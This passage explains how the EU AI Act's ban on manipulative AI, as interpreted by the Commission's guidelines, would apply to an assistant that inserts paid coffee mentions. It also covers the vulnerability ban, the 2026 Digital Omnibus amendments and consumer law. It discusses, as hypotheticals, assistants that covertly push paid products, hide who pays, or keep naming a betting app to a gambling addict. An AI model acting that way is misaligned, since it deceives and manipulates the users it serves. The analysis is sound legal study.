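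A two-year-old can't consent to being fed broccoli, so her parents have to decide for her. They have good reason to, because she has to eat something and they are responsible for her health. An advertiser who wants a child to like a cereal has no such responsibility.

### The European Union's ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation by AI systems. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

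The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions. A practice is banned only if it meets all four, with a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm. The right-hand column of the table is an interpretation of how the conditions apply to the paid coffee mentions, not a legal ruling.

| Condition | Paid coffee mentions that the user notices |
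|---|---|
| Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | Met |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Arguable |
| The techniques aim to distort behaviour materially, or do so, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently | Probably not met |
| The resulting behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | Almost certainly not met |

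Repetition that a person notices is probably not subliminal. The law refers to techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", and most of the Commission's examples involve things people can't consciously perceive, such as images that flash by too quickly. However, the guidelines also describe subliminal techniques as ones that leave a person unaware of the influence, how it works or its effects on their decisions. On a broad reading, this could include a brand name that the user reads every time without realising it affects how much he likes the brand. But the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high, which counts against the broad reading.

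Repetition that people notice could more easily count as purposefully manipulative, a category in which the Commission includes techniques that exploit cognitive biases. The Commission says the ban can apply even when people know about the influence but can't control or resist it. Nobody has to intend the manipulation, since an AI system may learn it in training. The coffee mentions might also be deceptive if the assistant presents them as neutral suggestions.

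The other two conditions are much harder to meet. Material distortion means a substantial effect on behaviour. Exposure that raises the chance of choosing one of two similar coffees from 50 to 55 per cent would probably not qualify. Under the guidelines, significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its assessment depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But the effects on individuals should still be material and significant in each case. If a million people each pay slightly too much for coffee, the company may make a great deal of money without harming anyone enough to break this rule.

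Some of the Commission's examples fall below the harm threshold. A chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking isn't likely to cause significant harm, and neither is a music service that matches songs to users' moods while limiting depressing ones. Under the guidelines, advertising isn't harmful manipulation in itself either. The ban would be more relevant to an assistant that kept mentioning a betting app to someone with a gambling problem, although those mentions could work by triggering a craving rather than by mere exposure.

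The Commission also gives consent some weight. It says an AI system that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a foreign language isn't manipulative if the system is transparent and users make a free and informed choice. This resembles the case of the man who asks for help with olives.

A separate ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. It doesn't require a subliminal or manipulative technique, so it could be easier to apply to a talking toy that keeps naming a brand of cereal to small children. But it still requires significant harm, which liking a brand of cereal is unlikely to cause.

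The guidelines are not binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended Article 5 in July 2026 but left the ban on manipulation unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

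Other EU laws have no such threshold of harm. One bans subliminal techniques in audiovisual advertising. Consumer law bans misleading practices that are likely to make an average consumer buy something they otherwise wouldn't, even if the loss is small. An assistant that hides who pays for its coffee suggestions is therefore more likely to break consumer law than the AI Act.
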